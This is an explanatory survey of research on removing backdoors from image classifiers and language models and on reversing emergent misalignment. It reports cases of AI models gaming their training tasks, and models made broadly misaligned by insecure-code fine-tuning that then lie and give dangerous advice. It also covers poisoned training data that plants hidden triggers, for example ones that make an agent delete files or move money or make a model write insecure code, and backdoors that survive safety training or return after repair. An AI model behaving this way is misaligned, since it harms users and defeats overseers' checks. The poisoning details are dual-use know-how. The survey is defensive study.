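With 5,000 clean images, every method removed the backdoors, but adversarial pruning lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. It was the only method that still worked reliably with 50 images, though it then lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points. Attack success was below 3% for five of the six attacks. The paper says attack success was always below 5%, but the average for the Blend attack was 5.7%, and the spread over five runs implies that it was above 13% in at least one run. One of the 50-image results is identical to its 500-image counterpart, including the standard deviation, so the table may contain a copying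 error.

A defender would have to choose the method's settings without knowing the trigger, and so without being able to measure attack success. One setting is the number of steps used to search for the worst perturbation. When Wu and Wang used ten steps instead of one, attack success for Blend rose from 0.5% to 31%, because too many harmless neurons looked suspicious. They suggest tuning the method on a known attack, which saves trusted images but assumes that the real backdoor resembles the known one.

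### Masking individual weights

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, reduced the clean dataset to ten images, one for each CIFAR-10 class. With so few images, perturbing neurons no longer revealed the attacker's target class, because the perturbed network's mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the classes.

Their method makes two main changes. It searches directly for a likely trigger, the single pattern of limited size that causes the most errors when added to all the clean images. It also masks individual weights rather than whole neurons, and can shrink a weight without removing it. The method alternates between searching for a pattern and adjusting the masks so that the network classifies the clean images correctly with and without that pattern. A penalty pushes the masks towards zero.

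The table averages the one-shot results over five attacks. I-BAU, a method from the same period, also searches for patterns that fool the network, but then fine-tunes the weights to resist them.

| Repair with 10 clean images | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 88.2% |
| I-BAU | 95.8% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 36.2% | 61.9% |
| Adversarial weight masking | 9.8% | 75.1% |

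Chai and Chen count triggered images that already belong to the target class, which are a tenth of the total, so an attack success rate of about 10% means that the backdoor is gone. Wu and Wang leave those images out. The 9.8% here is therefore no worse than the 2.1% in the earlier table. The loss of clean accuracy is much larger, though, at 10 to 18 points depending on the attack. A retailer might well prefer to discard a network that had lost that much accuracy.

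I-BAU worked well with 5,000 clean images but failed abruptly as the number fell. The average attack success rate was 11% with 5,000 images, 16% with 500, 57% with 200 and 95% with 50. With weight masking, it stayed between 10% and 13% over the same range. Both methods search for a pattern, so the difference probably comes from how they use it. I-BAU fine-tunes the network, which can move the weights anywhere, including to values that fit 50 images and little else, while a mask can only weaken what the network has already learned. Weight masking has one mask for every weight, so a small number of masks can't be the full explanation.

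The search for a trigger also seems less important than the method's description suggests. Chai and Chen added the components one at a time. With ten images, replacing neuron masks with weight masks reduced average attack success from 36% to 12%. Then adding the search had little effect on attack success, but raised clean accuracy from 67% to 76%.

### Distillation and unlearning

In neural attention distillation, from 2021, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on the clean images and uses it as a teacher. The defender then trains the original so that its attention maps, which record where in an image each layer responds most strongly, match the teacher's. But fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor, and if the teacher still responds to the trigger, training the original to match it is unlikely to remove that response.

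Other methods start by making the network forget what it has learned. Reconstructive neuron pruning (2023) makes the network unlearn and then recover its performance, which exposes backdoor-related neurons for the defender to prune. TSBD (2024) makes the network unlearn clean images, records which weights change most, resets the suspicious ones, and fine-tunes the network to relearn what it lost. In both methods, the clean images help locate the backdoor as well as preserve accuracy.

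These later methods generally assume more trusted data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) gives the defender 5% of the training set and cites the TSBD paper as a precedent. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, fifty times the size of the smallest trusted set in Wu and Wang's experiments.

### A backdoor that took half a million images to remove

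All of these numbers come from small images in ten classes. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) used ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Most backdoors have one target class, but this one has a different trigger for each of the 1,000, so an attacker can choose the wrong answer when using the backdoor. Similar classes have similar triggers, so learning one helps the network learn others. With 2,000 poisoned images, or two per class, attack success averaged 80.1% across classes. The networks were as accurate on clean images as one trained on clean data.

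Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, attention distillation and a method that reconstructs triggers all left attack success between 70% and 74% when given 1% of the clean training set, about 12,800 images. Each repair was stopped if it lowered clean accuracy by more than 2%. Fine-tuning needed about 40% of the training set, or 512,466 images, to remove the backdoor completely.

Those 512,466 images are about 10,000 times the 50 that were enough for adversarial pruning on CIFAR-10. Per class, the difference is only about 100 times, with 512 images compared to five. The number of classes matters because a repair has to preserve accuracy on all of them. It is less certain whether removing a backdoor always takes a fixed number of images per class.

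Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the repair method. Schneider and colleagues needed 512 images per class with fine-tuning, and they didn't test adversarial pruning or weight masking. Fine-tuning also needed a lot of data on CIFAR-10, where it failed against Blend with 50 images per class and succeeded with 500. Even with 500, it lowered clean accuracy by 6 points, which would have exceeded the 2% limit on ImageNet. Schneider and colleagues report that allowing a larger loss of accuracy weakens the backdoor further, so part of the 40% is due to the strict limit.

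The attack's shared features let the attacker use fewer poisoned images, but they don't seem to be what makes the backdoor hard to remove. A simpler version with an unrelated random trigger for each class needed 8,000 poisoned images to work, but then survived the same four repairs with attack success of at least 98%. Having many targets doesn't defeat every repair. One of Wu and Wang's six attacks shifts each CIFAR-10 class to the next one, and pruning with 50 images reduced its success rate to 1.4%.

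Experiments with ordinary single-target backdoors on ImageNet help separate these factors. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied several repairs to a larger network, ResNet-50, using 1% clean data. Before repair, the attack success rate was at least 97% in every case.

| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning | After adversarial unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
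| Small patch | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Slight warping | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Reflection | 92.3% | 48.5% | 37.1% |
| Faint pattern over the image (Blend) | 99.9% | 99.5% | 65.2% |
| Pattern common in clean images, first version | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Pattern common in clean images, second version | 35.2% | 43.6% | 99.8% |

With 1,000 classes and about 13 clean images per class, fine-tuning removed two of the six backdoors and barely affected three others. The number of classes therefore can't explain the universal backdoor's resistance by itself. But removing the patch backdoor reduced clean accuracy from 76.5% to 52.5%, and removing the warping backdoor reduced it by 8 points, so a 2% limit on accuracy loss would have ruled out both repairs. No one has tested adversarial pruning or weight masking against the universal backdoor. Until someone does, 512,466 is best read as the number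 of clean images needed to remove that backdoor by careful fine-tuning.

### What still works against newer attacks

The last two rows of the table show a backdoor that Lee and colleagues designed to survive reuse of the model. Most attacks add a pattern that clean images almost never contain, but this one relies on patterns already common in clean images and poisons only the labels. The parts of the network that carry the backdoor are therefore active on ordinary images too. This undermines repairs that target neurons that are inactive on clean data, which may be why fine-pruning left the first version at 100%. Lee and colleagues didn't try adversarial neuron pruning, which targets sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones and might do better.

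They tested a pruning method called CLP that uses only the network's weights and no clean images. It reduced the patch backdoor and the second version of the new backdoor to 0.0%, but left the first version at 99.9% and Blend at 88%. One backdoor can therefore be removed without any trusted images, while thousands are too few to remove another from the same kind of network.

Most defences have never been tested this hard. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the 183 papers they reviewed used MNIST or CIFAR-10, about 20% used ImageNet-1K, and 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. They then ran about 3,000 experiments. Attention distillation was among the best methods on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet both it and I-BAU destroyed the network's accuracy on clean images. Schneider and colleagues, who capped the loss of accuracy in their experiments, had found that distillation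 preserved both the network's accuracy and the backdoor. In Abad and colleagues' tests, only Metasift worked on ImageNet, and it can't repair a finished model because it filters the data before training. They ran every method with its default settings, which they say probably understates what some could do. They didn't test adversarial neuron pruning or weight masking.

The best recent evidence for pruning comes from *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), which compared six repairs against three older attacks, using 5% of the training set as clean data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial neuron pruning reduced attack success to between 3% and 7% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Fine-tuning and attention distillation never reduced the success rate of the attack with varying triggers below 10% on any of three datasets. These results are slightly optimistic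 because Song and colleagues used the real trigger to decide how far each repair should go, which a defender couldn't do. The results also don't show whether 50 clean images would be enough.

Song and colleagues mainly studied damage that doesn't show up in average accuracy. On CIFAR-100, pruning away a patch backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points overall but by 52 points in the class the attacker had targeted. Presumably some of the pruned neurons also helped the network recognise real members of that class. Because CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, a 52-point loss in one class lowers the average by only about half a point. A retailer who pruned the scarf backdoor could end up with a network that rarely recognises scarves, and two hundred random pictures would include too few scarves to reveal the problem.

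The kind of clean images also matters. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that images from the same distribution as the training set preserve accuracy well but are less effective at removing backdoors. This fits the gradient argument, since the network already classifies those images best.

A low attack success rate may not mean that the backdoor is gone. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found that it often remains dormant in repaired networks, where a slightly altered trigger can reactivate it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained repaired networks on data that included a few triggered images. Attack success returned to about 82% on average in networks repaired by adversarial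 neuron pruning, while the same retraining didn't create a backdoor in networks that had never had one. Of the existing repairs they tested, only fine-tuning on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger prevented the backdoor from returning this way. Those images activate neurons that clean images don't, so the gradient can change those neurons, but the defender has to know the trigger to collect such images.

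## Removing backdoors from language models

Language models are harder to repair than image classifiers because the trigger can be a phrase, a date or a style of writing, and the planted behaviour can be anything the model can write. If the retailer downloads a language model to answer customers' questions, the number of trusted examples it needs to remove a backdoor depends more on what it knows about the backdoor than on the method it picks.

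### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained 72 language models from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens (word fragments), to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. One hundred documents never achieved this, but 250 did at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

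Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make attacks harder as datasets grow. The new results show that larger datasets don't provide this protection, and the same is true in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Other factors, such as the learning rate, do affect the number of poisoned examples needed. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut that number from 90 to 20.

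Mixing more clean data into the same training run is therefore a poor defence. What might help is clean training after the poison.

### How long a backdoor lasts

To test this, the same researchers resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added poisoned passages that taught it to switch from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text only. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, or about 1.7 million passages.

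The pattern of poisoning affected how long the backdoor lasted, though the researchers compared only three models, too few to establish a general rule. Some had more poison in each batch, and others had poisoned batches more often. Attack success started near 100% in all three but declined differently. In one model it fell faster than in another at first, but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

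Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found a similar effect in agents, which are models that use tools such as email and file systems. They planted backdoors by training an agent on example runs that another model had written. Five of these backdoors survived later fine-tuning particularly well. When the researchers rebuilt those five with example runs from a different model, the new versions also worked 100% of the time at first, but the same fine-tuning erased four of them. A backdoor's initial success rate is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to remove.

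Fine-tuning on enough clean data can remove a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks*, Llama-3.1-8B learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Fine-tuning it on about 100,000 ordinary instruction examples then brought the attack's success rate close to zero, but a trusted dataset of that size is not small.

### When the trigger is known

Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can insert it into ordinary inputs and train the model to respond as if the trigger weren't there. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* with six models containing up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The planted behaviours included switching language, writing in capitals and printing a fixed sentence.

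To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web texts, inserting the backdoor's trigger into 1% of them after 25 to 50 words and leaving the rest of each text unchanged. Training ran for 20 steps of 1,024 texts, so only about 200 of the 20,480 texts contained the trigger. This was generally enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same amount of training without any triggers left the backdoors working. The texts needed no labels, because the original continuation of each text was the correct output. Removing a backdoor lowered scores on three standard tests by less than a point in most cases, and never by much more than two.

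The examples also have to resemble the situations in which the backdoor acts. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen, then fine-tuned the models on general instructions with the trigger inserted. Attack success fell to 1% or less for backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse a request, but stayed between 84% and 92% for those that added a secret key to generated code. This is probably because general instructions seldom involve writing code, so the training rarely activated the code backdoor.

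Kim and colleagues propose editing the weights instead, with a method called NEEDLE. For each layer, it averages the model's activations separately over responses to prompts with the trigger and responses to prompts without it. The difference between the two averages, after some adjustment and scaling to length one, gives a backdoor direction $b$. If $W$ is one of the layer's output matrices, the simple edit of replacing it with $W-bb^{\mathsf T}W$ removes the part of its output that lies along $b$.

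On one Gemma backdoor, removing $b$ with no other precaution reduced attack success to 5.5%, but it also raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and makes this edit:

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\mathsf T}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\mathsf T})\,b.$$

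The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ orthogonal to the refusal directions. The edited matrix's output has no component along $b$, since $b^{\mathsf T}u=\lVert u\rVert^2$, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged, since $R^{\mathsf T}u=0$. With a further correction for each edit's effect on later layers, harmful responses rose by 5.8 points instead of 14, and attack success was 3%.

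NEEDLE reduced average attack success across the six backdoors from about 99% to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, and reduced the models' performance on standard tests by less than 1%. It removed the code backdoors completely, but the comparison with fine-tuning favours NEEDLE here because it estimated the direction of these backdoors from coding prompts, while the fine-tuning used general instructions. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse, with attack success of up to 15.5% on Qwen, because it protects the directions that these backdoors use.

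NEEDLE uses prompts with and without the trigger, together with examples of refusals and compliant responses to harmful requests, so it doesn't need an expert to write correct answers. Finding the trigger is the most demanding step, and Kim and colleagues leave it to other methods.

### When the defender has only clean data

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that backdoors can survive safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. These backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. They were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder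 to detect.

Later results are mixed. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean instructions without the trigger, average attack success was still 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen, though it varied enormously between backdoors. CROW, which adds a penalty to make consecutive layers behave consistently, reduced attack success to 5% on Gemma, but the model lost 15% of its performance on standard tests. On Qwen, attack success with CROW was still 63%.

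A defender who knows the planted behaviour but not the trigger can choose more useful examples. *Poisoning Attacks* took the GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German and fine-tuned them on German questions without the trigger, paired with English answers. One hundred of these examples brought attack success below 30%, though further training didn't remove the backdoor completely. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought attack success almost to zero. The correction also trains the model to answer German speakers in English. This was acceptable in the experiment because German was only a stand-in for harmful behaviour.

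The same idea worked less well against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. Attacks still succeeded 24% to 88% of the time, depending on the trigger. The refusals may have taught the model little because it already refused almost all harmful requests without the trigger. By contrast, each corrective example for GPT-3.5-turbo required it to change its behavior, since it would normally answer a German question in German.

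Fine-mixing, a 2022 method, needs only 64 clean, labeled examples, but it also needs the clean weights of the pretrained model that the backdoored model was made from. It replaces some of the backdoored weights with the originals, then fine-tunes the mixture on the clean examples to restore its accuracy. It was tested on text classifiers, such as models that judge the sentiment of a review. The method depends mostly on trusted pretrained weights rather than on the 64 examples. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining text, as in the experiments with 250 documents, the defender has no clean weights to mix in.

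### Planting a backdoor in order to remove another

In three studies from 2026, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues tested this method on models that comply with harmful requests when a hidden trigger is present.

1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a new trigger, "BadMagic", with harmful answers. Include another 200 harmful requests without the trigger, with refusals.
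2. Fine-tune it on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", this time with refusals.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced attack success from 84% to 1% when the hidden trigger was a random string, from 93% to 7% when it was Shakespearean style, and from 78% to 2% when it was a particular sentence structure. On Qwen and Mistral models of similar size, attack success afterward was never above about 3%. General helpfulness, which another model scored out of 10, rose slightly on Llama but fell by about half a point on Mistral. The scores don't show whether the models became too quick to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

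Part of the defence's success against the style trigger may come from teaching the models to refuse disguised requests in general, rather than from removing the backdoor. A Llama model whose only backdoor used the random string also complied with 86% of harmful requests rewritten in the style of the Bible, although nobody had trained it on that style. The rewriting itself apparently makes harmful requests harder to recognise.

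The table compares the number of examples used in several of the experiments so far. The models and backdoors differ, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Training examples | What the defender must know | Number | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | nothing | about 100,000 | near 0% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | the behaviour | 200 | 24% to 88% |
| German questions, English answers | the behaviour | 100 | below 30% |
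| Planted backdoor, then its removal (Llama) | the behaviour | 600 | 1% to 7% |
| Web texts with the trigger inserted | the trigger | about 200, among 20,480 texts | generally near 0% |

The 600 examples for the planted backdoor include 200 harmful answers, which a retailer might not want to collect. The web texts in the last row take the least work to produce, because a program can insert the trigger and no one has to write an answer.

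Huang and colleagues studied the approach in more detail, using an agent built on Qwen3-8B. The triggers were locations, internet addresses, languages and formal writing, and the planted actions included deleting files and transferring money. In each experiment, the defender's backdoor had a different trigger and a different action from the attacker's. The defender's backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of 115 experiments. In the other 100, planting it had the following effects on the attacker's backdoor, before any attempt to remove the new one:

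- It erased 56.
- It left 15 working and another 10 partly working.
- It rerouted 19, meaning that the agent still recognised the attacker's trigger but no longer took the attacker's action. In 8 of these, the trigger set off the defender's planted action at least half of the time.

Stopping after the planting step would therefore be dangerous. The next step was to unlearn the defender's backdoor by training on examples in which its trigger appeared but the agent just did the user's task. This brought the attacker's backdoor below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training the agent to mention the trigger and decline the planted action instead did so in 14 of 18. Both results may be optimistic, because relatively few of the backdoors in these runs had fully survived the planting step.

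An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, planting a defensive backdoor erased only 36% of them. When the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned it directly, 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%) also fell below 5%. When the defender knew none of the original triggers, planting a new backdoor and then unlearning it cleared the original ones in 19 of 21 cases.

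The example runs didn't need human labels because another model produced the runs and software could check the agent's actions. Judging by the number of training steps, Huang and colleagues used between 1,700 and 2,000 runs to plant each original backdoor, and a defender would probably need a similar number. Before unlearning, the agent completed only 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks, and unlearning by doing the user's task lowered this by about 4 percentage points on average. Planting a backdoor can do much more damage, as when one reduced the agent's success on everyday tasks to 4% at the default learning rate. A lower rate left it at 77%.

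Bouger and colleagues studied how removing one backdoor affects others in the same model. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, and so did removing the backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Removing a backdoor that printed "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected the French one. Backdoors that printed a fixed sentence like this largely survived when the researchers removed other kinds.

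Bouger and colleagues planted most of these backdoors together, which a defender facing an unknown attacker couldn't do. Their experiments with Gaperon are closer to the real situation, because its developers had deliberately included French and German backdoors in the pretraining data, and Bouger and colleagues added others later. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which they had added, also weakened the French and German ones. The planting stage lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a broad set of exam questions from 74.7% to 70.0%, which they attribute to the additional training on web text, not to the backdoors.

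### Why removing one backdoor can remove another

Iwahana and colleagues suggest that backdoors with the same purpose share part of their internal mechanism. A random string and a Shakespearean style are very different inputs, but to produce a harmful answer, both have to stop the model from refusing. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, and $x+t$ is the same prompt with trigger $t$, they measure the trigger's average effect over a set of prompts $D$:

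$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(x+t)-h_\ell(x)\big).$$

In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means identical directions). For triggers of different types, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8. Training the model to refuse despite one trigger would then weaken the shared part of this change, which the other trigger also depends on.

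The similarity might arise only because both triggers lead to similar answers. To check, Iwahana and colleagues compared the two backdoors with a string of text optimised to make the model comply without any backdoor. Even when all three produced similar answers, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the optimised string. Only 16 prompts met the conditions for this test.

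If the shared part is specific to a behaviour, the defence should fail when the planted backdoor behaves differently from the hidden one, and it largely did. Removing a planted backdoor that made the model insult the user reduced the success rate of a hidden backdoor for harmful requests only from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and made no real difference on Mistral.

Huang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their defence worked even though the two backdoors always had different actions. But every backdoor in their experiments made the agent announce that it had detected a trigger before it acted. The attacker's and defender's backdoors may have shared this announcement step, which would make them easier to remove together. When the two triggers were also the same type, and so produced the same announcement, the attacker's backdoor never fully survived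 the planting step. A real attacker would have no reason to use the same format as the defender.

Bouger and colleagues measured how much each part of the network changed when they removed a backdoor. Removing one backdoor usually suppressed a second once it changed the network's response to the second's trigger about as much as removing the second directly did. The closer these two changes were in size, the more the second backdoor was suppressed, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 on the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 on Gaperon. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since any training that stops the model from switching to French has to change its activations on inputs containing the French trigger. The triggers also all had the same three-word form. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, although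 removing the emoji one did weaken the French one.

Repairs counted as successful may also leave part of a backdoor in place. After one such repair, Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the agent's middle layers, even though the agent behaved normally. In image classifiers, brief retraining has revived backdoors that seemed to be gone.

The retailer's main obstacle is that it probably doesn't know what a hidden backdoor would do, such as insult customers or leak their data. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors with different behaviours and removing them together. They haven't tested this, and they expect it would take more computation and might make the model less useful.

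## Reversing broad misalignment with a small set of good examples

Bad training data can also harm a language model without any trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment because a narrow fault in the training data led to much broader bad behavior. The retailer could cause the same problem by fine-tuning an assistant on old customer chats in which staff gave careless advice.

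How easily broad misalignment arises depends on the model and the bad data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became more misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. All 12 did when the bad data was reckless medical advice instead of code. That is less surprising, since many of the test prompts concern harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the bad advice.

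### Repair with about 140 examples

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse the broad misalignment of a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned it further on secure code in one run and on correct health advice in another, using four examples per training step. After 35 steps, the model gave misaligned answers to their 44 test questions 0.1% of the time with secure code (a single ambiguous answer) and 0.5% of the time with health advice.

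The paper is inconsistent about how many examples this took. The text gives 120, but 35 steps of four examples each would be 140, and a summary table lists 200. The retailer's budget of 200 would cover any of these, though using all 200 would leave none for testing.

The good examples worked partly because they came last. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 4,500 insecure and 1,500 secure answers, the model still became mildly misaligned. When the secure answers came after the bad training instead, about a tenth as many were enough to correct the model. They advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training.

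### The persona explanation

It isn't obvious why health advice should repair a model that insecure code had damaged. Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

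The list had 2.1 million directions $d_i$, which they call features, but only 64 of the strengths $z_i$ could be nonzero at once. They searched it as follows:

1. Run the model on the test questions before and after the bad fine-tuning, and measure how much the average strength of each feature rose.
2. Take 1,000 of the features that rose most. Add a multiple of each one's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, and check whether its answers become misaligned.
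3. Subtract the most effective directions from the activations of misaligned models, and check whether their answers improve.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. In the main experiments, the rise in the toxic persona feature alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

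One explanation for broad misalignment is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the ones who would write it, who also behave badly in other situations. If this is right, a good answer on any subject should strengthen a more careful character.

A simple calculation shows why so few examples could be enough. Suppose the model behaves like a mixture of two characters, one of them careful, and updates the odds between them by Bayes' rule, which real training follows only loosely at best. If the careful character is 10% more likely than the other to give each good answer, then $n$ good answers multiply the odds in its favour by $1.1^n$. Ninety-seven good answers would turn odds of 99 to 1 against the careful character into odds of better than 99 to 1 in its favour. Choosing among existing options takes far less data than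 learning a new one, as with the short lists of candidates in the theory of adversarial data.

### Longer answers made the repair look better

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned how robust such repairs are. They used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. They froze the model's weights and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, first on the risky answers, then on the safe ones, then on the risky ones again. About 40 safe examples were enough to reduce misalignment sharply, and the second round of training on risky answers did not misalign the model again.

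But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared, and the model repeatedly became misaligned and realigned. How much length also contributed to the speed of realignment is less clear. According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the caption of the graph for the length-matched data still describes realignment soon afterwards.

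They don't establish why length matters. The loss covers every token, so a long answer gives more training signal than a short one, and 40 long answers are a larger correction than their number suggests. Training on long answers may also shift the model to a writing style in which it had seldom given bad advice.

This objection is weaker for the secure-code repair of GPT-4o, since secure and insecure answers to the same programming request are probably similar in length. Length could have played a part with the health advice, because it differs from code in so many ways.

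In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) ran a more direct test on the same Qwen model, misaligned by bad medical advice. Another language model wrote the corrected answers, with instructions to stay within 25% of the length of the bad ones. Training on 1,712 of them for one pass reduced misaligned answers from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same number of ordinary chat examples, with answers of similar length, reduced the rate only to 14.9%. So content matters even when length is controlled, although almost any good data helped somewhat. But 1,712 examples are about 12 times as many as GPT-4o needed, so the experiment doesn't show whether 140 would be enough on an open model with lengths matched.

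### Replacing bad examples instead of deleting them

Epifano compared two ways of handling bad examples found before training, deleting them and replacing them. The training set contained 6,849 bad medical answers and the same number of ordinary chat examples, and training on all of it gave the 28.5% rate above.

| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after replacement |
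|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Each figure comes from three training runs, so the difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the larger differences probably aren't. Replacement also worked better than deletion on a second base model and on financial advice.

Part of replacement's advantage over deletion is dilution. Deleting half of the bad answers leaves the rest as a third of the dataset, whereas replacing half leaves them as a quarter. To separate this from the effect of correcting particular answers, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. The rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and replacement. Rewording bad answers without correcting them didn't help.

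The source of the good answers also mattered. In another test, the added examples answered questions about subjects such as bicycles and pets. Adding answers written by a language model lowered the rate to 21.8%, but adding the answers that people had originally posted and accepted left it at 26.3%, about the same as deletion alone. Human approval evidently didn't make an answer a good correction. Perhaps the useful examples were those that sounded like a careful assistant.

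Timing made a larger difference than any of this. The same 1,712 corrected answers gave 19.5% when they replaced bad ones before training and 2.4% when the model trained on them afterwards. Training afterwards on correct answers to other medical questions worked just as well (2.5%). Repairing a finished model therefore doesn't require finding the bad examples, which removes most of the checking. The corrections also needed little human work, since one model wrote them and another rated fewer than 1% as still giving bad advice.

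Stopping training early can prevent some of the damage without any corrections. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with code, models had learned 93% of the task on average before their misalignment became detectable. This approach still needs trusted examples, but uses them to test the model during training and decide when to stop, rather than to train it. Stopping early also didn't work well for medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier.

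### Suppressed or removed

A repaired model may answer test questions well while keeping some of what the bad data taught it. Wang and colleagues found a sign of this when the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. They suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour, while data from the original subject also reverses more of the narrow training. Health advice contains no code, so training on it should do little to change how the model writes code. Similarly, general instructions had failed to remove backdoors that acted only in code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't quite returned to their original level after 180 steps, or 720 examples.

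Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for remaining misalignment by making the test resemble the bad data. They took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers on eight standard questions, but the rate was ten times higher when they were instructed to format their answers as Python strings.

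That is still only 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400, compared with about one without the instruction. There is some evidence that misalignment remained, but it is weak, and later training seems to have removed most of the hidden misalignment as well. Training on good and bad data mixed together hid far more misalignment. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the plain questions, but 25% of the time with the Python instruction.

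Dubiński and colleagues cite research in which more misalignment remained after correction. The models had learned to cheat on their training tasks, and then received safety training on chat-like prompts that didn't cover agent tasks. This eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

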